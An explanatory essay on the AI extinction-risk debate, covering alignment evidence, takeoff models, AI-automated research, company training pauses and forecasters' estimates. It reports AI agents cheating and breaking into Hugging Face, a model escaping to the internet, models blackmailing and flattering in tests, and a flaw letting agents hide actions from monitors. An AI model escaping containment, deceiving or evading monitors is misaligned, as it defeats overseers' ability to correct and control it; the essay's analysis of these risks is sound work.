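Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". That may well be correct, though a company rating its own product has an obvious interest in the result. A model can be low-risk because it has good values or because it isn't capable of doing much harm, and only the first reason would still apply to a superintelligence.

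Optimists and pessimists also disagree about what the experiments show. Optimists point out that researchers have found and measured faults and greatly reduced them, often within a year or two of discovery. They also note that models have learned general lessons from a few principles, which good character would require. Pessimists point out that training has produced motives nobody intended, such as the urge to help other agents cheat. They add that researchers have tested every fix on systems too weak to defeat humanity, so the tests don't show what a repaired model would do if it were strong enough.

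Soares and an optimist can agree about the cause of the Hugging Face attack and draw opposite conclusions. Soares says that you don't get what you train for. An optimist can answer that OpenAI did get what it trained for, because it had accidentally rewarded cheating, and that better rewards will produce better behavior. The optimist is probably right about the cheating. But OpenAI admits that at the scale of its training, it can't ensure that every problem has an honest solution, so it can't know everything it is rewarding or be sure what it is training for.

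### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares would read any evidence as support for their pessimism. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about how training shapes motives should make testable predictions about today's models. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior proves little about the motives of a model trained to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. He might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but without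 specific evidence of a plot, nobody should take the second possibility seriously.

The comparison with the coworker leaves out our long experience of what people who bring cookies are usually like. Nobody has comparable experience with AI. The coworker also did not go through millions of rounds of training that rewarded him for seeming generous. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that the mere possibility of a hidden motive is not evidence for one.

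Barnett and colleagues also say that the examples in the book's online supplement support a different theory from the book's. These include models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered their users, and praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues call such behavior all too human, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted alien motives. The later research on villain stories in the training data tends to support Barnett and colleagues. The LessWrong user S.K., who annotated the essay line by line, replies that some behavior really is strange, such as several models' obsession with spirals. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, because aligning an AI that had them might be as hard as keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis.

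Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every parameter in a network directly, so they think it is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably grow up to agree. S.K. points out that upbringing often fails too, as the history of extramarital sex shows.

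This is a good objection to relying on evolution as the main evidence. But direct control over the network only ensures that a model fits its training. The model that learned to write insecure code fitted its training well, yet it unexpectedly gave hostile answers on other subjects.

The central charge is about what counts as evidence. An observation favors one theory over another only if the two implied different probabilities for it beforehand. Suppose someone thinks the pessimistic and optimistic theories are equally likely. If today's chatbots had a 99 percent chance of mostly behaving well under the optimistic theory and a 90 percent chance under the pessimistic one, then seeing them behave well should lower her confidence in pessimism only from 50 to about 48 percent. If the chance under the pessimistic theory was just 10 percent, her confidence should fall to about 9 percent.

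Pessimists say that even a hostile AI would behave well until it expected to win. If so, good behavior from weak systems is not evidence against their theory. It doesn't help optimists either, because their prediction that a superintelligence would behave well is just as hard to test in advance.

Barnett and colleagues suspect that the real case was closer to the second. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly, and only afterward explained that it fitted their theory. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares should have become somewhat less confident. Not doing so would be a mistake in how they updated their beliefs, and would not show that the theory is false or untestable.

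### Results that would count against each side

No experiment on a weak model can prove what a superintelligence would do, but several possible results should shift the views of an honest person on either side of the debate.

The easiest test would be to take the models that Chen and colleagues repaired and train them for a long time on difficult, unrelated tasks. If the models became deceptive again, that would be strong evidence against the hope that training instills lasting values. If the repairs lasted, even in larger models given much more training, pessimists would need to explain why such stable values should later change.

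The Hugging Face attack suggests another test. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and whether a developer's planned remedies address the cause. OpenAI could remove the mistaken rewards, train a similar model, and give it impossible tasks without any reminder to behave. If the model reported that it couldn't finish, that would be good evidence for the optimists. If it found a new way to break out, that would suggest that developers were removing particular bad habits but not the underlying motive.

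Researchers could also compare how models behave in tests they recognize and in situations they believe are real. If more capable models behaved worse when they thought nobody was testing them, optimists could no longer rely much on good test results. If the difference disappeared as models improved, even when misconduct would clearly have benefited them, pessimists should lower their estimate of the danger. They could still say that a superintelligence might behave differently once it was sure of winning, but they would have less reason to expect it.

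## Whether mistakes could be corrected in time

Since experiments on weak models can't show what a superintelligence would do, everyone in this dispute relies to some extent on finding mistakes and fixing them. Goertzel wants time to study artificial toddlers, Bostrom wants a pause once AGI exists, and the companies use what went wrong with one model to train the next. Even someone who would welcome worthy successors needs time to recognize an unworthy one. People may have that time if AI improves gradually, but in a hard takeoff they may have no chance to correct the first serious mistake.

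### The first critical try

People often make dangerous machines safer by learning from accidents. Early aircraft killed many of their pilots, and the survivors changed the designs. Yudkowsky argues that this can't work for an AI able to defeat humanity, because nobody would be left to change anything. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he says that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", although people can test their methods only on weaker systems.

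In his argument, researchers can run thousands of experiments, but always on systems that would lose if they attacked. Suppose a safety method has worked on twenty generations of models in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance of another success after *n* successes at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 95 percent in this case. That figure would be uncomfortable even if the next model were like the first twenty, and the first model that could win differs from them in the most important way.

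The best reply is that gradual progress would produce failed attempts. There would be models with a 1 percent chance of taking over, then models with a 5 percent chance, and so on. A hostile model might act too early because it overrated its chances or expected its developers to replace it soon. People would then catch it and learn from the attempt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted even though they had no prospect of defeating humanity. But if a single training run raises the chance from 1 percent to 99 percent, there will be no failed attempts to learn from.

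Speed affects how much practice people get before the critical try, but there will be a critical try at any speed. Even people who had watched earlier models fail might have fixed only the faults they could see.

Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano has long expected a fairly gradual takeoff. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". At the same time, he announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

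### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed mainly about whether a single system could outpace the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought a small AI project could overtake everyone else, perhaps with only a few deep insights. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do. He also argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would have no full precedent in history. Scientists have improved their tools and methods for centuries, but they could never rewrite their own brains. Because an AI could, the project might take the lead in weeks or even hours.

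Hanson replied that progress rarely works that way. Most innovations are small, many different people find them, and they spread because others copy or buy them. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to make people better at improving their own tools. The tools changed the world, but they did not put Engelbart's team far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected an AI project to need a great deal of knowledge, and to find it easier to trade for most of it than to work everything out alone.

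He thought the change could be fast. He estimated that the world economy took hundreds of thousands of years to double when people were foragers, about a thousand when they were farmers, and about fifteen once they had industry. Another transition on that scale, driven by machine intelligence, might cut the doubling time to months or weeks. But the growth would be spread across the whole economy, with many firms and machines keeping up with each other.

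Hanson was closer to the truth about whether one project would get far ahead of the others. The best AI systems need huge amounts of computing power, and several companies have stayed within months of each other. Yudkowsky seems to have been closer on how the systems would work, since a few general methods applied at great scale have achieved far more than knowledge that programmers entered piece by piece. Nobody has yet seen what happens once AI does most of the research, which is the question they cared about most.

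Hanson's scenario also offers limited reassurance. If the economy doubled every month, the machines might keep pace with each other, but courts, parliaments and safety researchers might fall behind all of them.

### When growth becomes an explosion

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion makes the growth of capability depend on capability itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *r* × *C*^*a*.

Here *C* is the level of capability, *r* sets the starting rate, and the exponent *a* measures how strongly better AI speeds up the making of better AI. If *C* starts at 1 and *r* is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 percent a year whatever *a* is. After that the paths separate:

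| Years | *a* = ½ | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | – |

When *a* is 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage increase every year. When *a* is below 1, capability keeps rising but the percentage falls, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. When *a* is above 1, the percentage rises as capability does, and capability becomes infinite after 1/[*r*(*a* − 1)] years. With *r* = 0.1, this takes 10 years for *a* = 2, where the solution is *C* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), but 100 years for *a* = 1.1, so an exponent slightly above 1 is no reason to expect an explosion soon.

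Explosive growth is hard to recognize in its early years. At year 5, halfway to the point where the explosive path becomes infinite, it is only about a fifth above the exponential one, and errors in measuring capability could easily hide the difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a different model, which defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. It finds that this number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1.

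Suppose people need a year to find and repair a serious fault. On the explosive path, the AI becomes 11 percent more capable in the first year and doubles in capability between years 8 and 9. If people start a repair at year 8.9, they finish it at year 9.9, when the AI is eleven times as capable as it was when they started.

Nothing real becomes infinite, because chips and electricity run short and experiments take time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. Good's four-year series behaves like this because each redesign takes half as long as the last. If every redesign instead took three months and squared the level of capability, a system that started at 2 would go to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. This is much faster than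 exponential growth, but the level is finite on every date.

These limits rule out an infinite intelligence explosion, but an explosion that stopped after a hundredfold gain might already have put the system beyond correction.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI systems were completing 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It has nevertheless reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

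Those findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Automating half the work would double the speed, automating 90 percent would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent would make it a hundred times as fast. So the pace could look ordinary until automation was nearly complete and then rise steeply. The calculation is crude, because agents also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, but it shows why a steady pace in 2026 isn't much reassurance about later years.

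Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, with no extra people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

1. the percentage by which training methods improve when research effort grows by 1 percent, which they put at about 1;
2. the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI;
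3. the number of points gained when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, which happens in their model exactly when the exponent *a* for training methods is above 1. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

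The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Even 9 percent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and faster engineering raises total research output by less than it raises the engineers' own output.

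But 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points multiplied engineers' productivity by 1.1 and the last eight multiplied it by 3.6, each of the later points added about 17 percent, which is over the threshold. Nobody has published data good enough to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening now but could begin in the near future.

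An intelligence explosion might also stall quickly. If a piece of software already runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency, no AI could more than double it. Researchers may run out of chips for experiments or good data for training. Progress might also speed up only where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and remain slow elsewhere. That smaller explosion might still be dangerous, since programming skill is most of what an AI needs to break into other people's computers.

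Two weeks later, 22 researchers published a more urgent assessment, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who signed in a personal capacity. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, while a company that had automated the work could run AI systems equivalent to millions of people. They think preliminary evidence suggests this could make up for diminishing returns and for the tasks that are hard to automate.

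In some models the researchers cite, progress speeds up tenfold in a year and a half, so that a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) says the year and a half starts when automation is complete, which hasn't happened. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the researchers say the intelligence explosion has not begun but the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. They also list factors that could slow progress, including the three months or more it takes to train a large model. To fit a year's progress into five weeks, developers would have to shorten that time or find most of their improvements without training a large model from scratch.

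These two papers disagree less than their tone suggests, since both place the threshold in the future, possibly the near future. Other experts are more skeptical. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, some participants saw AI's role in research as a path to full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also worry that people would understand the systems less and have less time to notice and correct problems. OpenAI had about two months between its agents' first messages to each other and the attack on Hugging Face. At ten times the present speed, about twenty months' worth of progress would happen in that time. AI could also speed up repairs, as Anthropic's automated researchers did for known faults. But somebody still has to discover the fault, agree that it is serious and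 decide to stop, and most of that happens at human speed.

### The pauses

The companies have sometimes paused work after an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It suspended reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organizations' systems, said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

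OpenAI had to stop again in September, about a week after Amodei called for a slower pace, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and much of their internal use. The pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

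During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, resumed training on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards.

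So warnings did change OpenAI's behavior, and it used the time to find and repair faults. But the August pause did not prevent the September escape. The repairs reported in October were mostly to the containment around the models, and OpenAI gave the current state of alignment research as one reason for keeping the models offline. Vinge doubted in 1993 that this kind of confinement would work. It can work if the people confining a system are better than the system at finding security flaws, but OpenAI already needs AI agents to find them.

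The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several more weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the two organizations have not checked the fixes.

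A company that paused would lose more ground to rivals if AI were improving faster. If progress were ten times as fast as today, an eleven-day pause would give a rival nearly four months of progress at today's pace, which could be the company's whole lead. Companies would therefore find it hardest to stop during an intelligence explosion, when an uncorrected mistake would be most dangerous. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare beforehand, with a limit on how fast capabilities can grow, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements that would let a country slow down without fear of falling behind.

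## How likely forecasters think extinction is, and why they disagree

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from well under 1 percent to more than 95 percent. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they have been answering different questions.

### Different people, different questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of that survey. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"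 (2023 wording, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has asked narrower questions. In its 2022 tournament, experts exchanged arguments with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. For the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. These are for a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years.

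| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | Over 10% of people dead, by 2100 | 2% |
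| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | Over 10% of people dead, by 2100 | 10% |

Only the two figures from 2022 are about extinction alone. Scher told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance that everyone dies would be nearer 2.5 percent. The panel's figures are also too high to use as estimates of extinction, because they would include a disaster that killed a billion people and spared everyone else.

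In the rapid-progress scenario the panel considered, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert thinks this would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as it would be with slow progress. But Yudkowsky's estimate is about 250 times the superforecasters', so most of their disagreement must be about something other than the pace of progress.

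### Who answers, and how people ask

About 15 percent of the researchers invited to the survey responded in 2023, and about 10 percent did in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave the bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If only 20 percent of the researchers who didn't respond would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 23 percent. The survey could also understate concern, because researchers at the leading companies now publish less and so receive fewer invitations. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the method because they misunderstand it.

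A self-selected group can give very different answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question, and their median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave even odds that all of them could be automated by 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such framing effects are common in expert surveys. Answers about extinction have been steadier. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and her co-authors found that between 38 and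 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of those who answered in 2024 put the probability at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Still, most researchers agree that the risk is too large to ignore, so Hanania overstates the disagreement a bit when he concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything.

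### Named estimates

Yudkowsky puts the chance that superintelligence will annihilate humanity above 95 percent. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1 to 40 percent as an example. Toby Ord estimates about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. That category includes extinction but also other permanent disasters.

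Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Ord's figure covers a century, over which a 10 percent risk every decade would add up to 65 percent. The risk need not stay constant, though, and someone might expect most of it to come in the next few years.

*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

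Others doubt that anyone should give a number. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent. Some other respondents called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others said too little is known to make an estimate (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

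### Two months of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who disagree about AI risk would agree if they talked to each other for long enough. It brought together 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent about two months reading and debating each other's arguments. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

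The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Their estimates changed little over two months of argument. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

The two groups mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90 percent. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the skeptics gave 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. So the skeptics mostly doubted that AI would destroy humanity so soon and so completely, but they weren't confident that it would turn out well.

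The institute also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change the participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

No such question could do much more, because a skeptic whose estimates are consistent can go from a very low estimate to a high one only after an event she thought very unlikely. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the chance that METR will find such an AI at 10 percent. If the finding would raise her estimate to *x*, then 10 percent of *x* can't exceed 0.12 percent, so *x* can't exceed 1.2 percent. For the finding to raise her estimate to 20 percent, she would have to put the chance of the finding at 0.6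 percent or less.

The METR question has until 2030 to resolve. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to part of it because the agents broke into another company's systems. But METR's investigators were reconstructing what the agents had done, and did not test whether a model could keep copying itself while people tried to shut it down.

The 2026 panel's forecasts suggest a similar disagreement. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, compared with the median expert's 62 percent. Some forecasters expected such events to prompt governments to act before anything much worse happened. Someone who thinks an AI would give no warning until it was sure of winning can agree that these smaller disasters are likely and still expect extinction.

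### Multiplying the steps

Another way to make an estimate is to divide the path to disaster into steps, give each a probability, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically in the world (65 percent).
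2. People have strong incentives to build it (80 percent).
3. Building an aligned version is much harder than building a misaligned one that people would still want to use (40 percent).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

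The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Both figures are for a permanent loss of control, not for extinction.

A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same method against the book's near certainty. He thinks there is a 90 percent chance that somebody will build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training will leave them dangerously misaligned, a 30 percent chance that better methods will then fail too, a 40 percent chance that no near miss will persuade people to shut them down, and an 80 percent chance that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. That gives

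0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

He points out that even five steps at 80 percent each multiply to only about 33 percent, so someone who is nearly certain of doom must be nearly certain of every step. The 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI, and he adds roughly 8 percent for other ways AI might lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Multiplying the chances of each step gives the right answer only if each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to estimate that way. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of the five steps has a 98 percent chance if it is hard and a 62 percent chance if it is easy. Each step on its own has an 80 percent chance, and multiplying five of those gives 33 percent. The chance of all five is actually about 50 percent, because each step that happens makes it more likely that alignment is hard,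 and so that the remaining steps will happen too.

The critic says his figures already take the earlier steps into account. But if ordinary training had failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, which would make better methods less likely to work too. Raising his figures for the third and fourth steps to 60 percent each brings the total from 2.6 to about 8 percent. His conclusion therefore depends less on the number of steps than on how well he has estimated the later ones, assuming the first few have gone wrong.

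Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, Trump's chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 percent. The example shows how easily a list of stages can make something look unlikely, though it doesn't refute the method, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

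These lists make doom look unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of several conditions, and Soares objects to the way they are drawn up. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that it is survival that requires several things to go right. Someone has to solve the technical problem, the organization that builds the AI has to use the solution properly, and the world has to be in a fit state to benefit. If each of these had a 50 percent chance, given the others, humanity's chance of surviving would be 12.5 percent.

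Each list leaves out possibilities that would help the other side. The critic's list treats a shutdown after a near miss as permanent, but people might start again a few years later. Soares's list treats a technical solution as essential, but humanity could also survive by never building a superintelligence. Listing the steps is still useful because it shows where two people disagree. For example, Carlsmith's third step, on how hard alignment is, accounts for much more of his disagreement with Yudkowsky than his second step does.

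### No record to check

Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 10 percent of the days they gave a 10 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and no one would survive to check the forecasts if it did.

The same forecasters also answered easier questions whose outcomes are now known. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust both groups on the speed of AI progress, and the superforecasters a little more. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are right that a very capable AI wouldn't kill everyone.

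If someone who can't tell which forecaster to trust averages their estimates, the result will depend heavily on the most pessimistic one she takes seriously. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in the critic's estimate of 2.6 percent and gives the remaining weight to Yudkowsky's 95 percent. Her own estimate should then be about 12 percent, with 9.5 percentage points coming from Yudkowsky's estimate, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

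A low estimate also isn't always a reason to do less. One of Hanania's readers notes that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or severely restrict the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 50 percent without a strict law and 2 percent with one, and is 90 percent sure that the law will pass. Her overall estimate is about 7 percent. A legislator who voted against the law because 7 percent seemed low would help raise the risk to 50 percent.

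Even if people agreed on the probability of extinction, they would still disagree about what to do. A 10 percent risk is far below Bostrom's simplest break-even level of 97 percent, but Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent risk.
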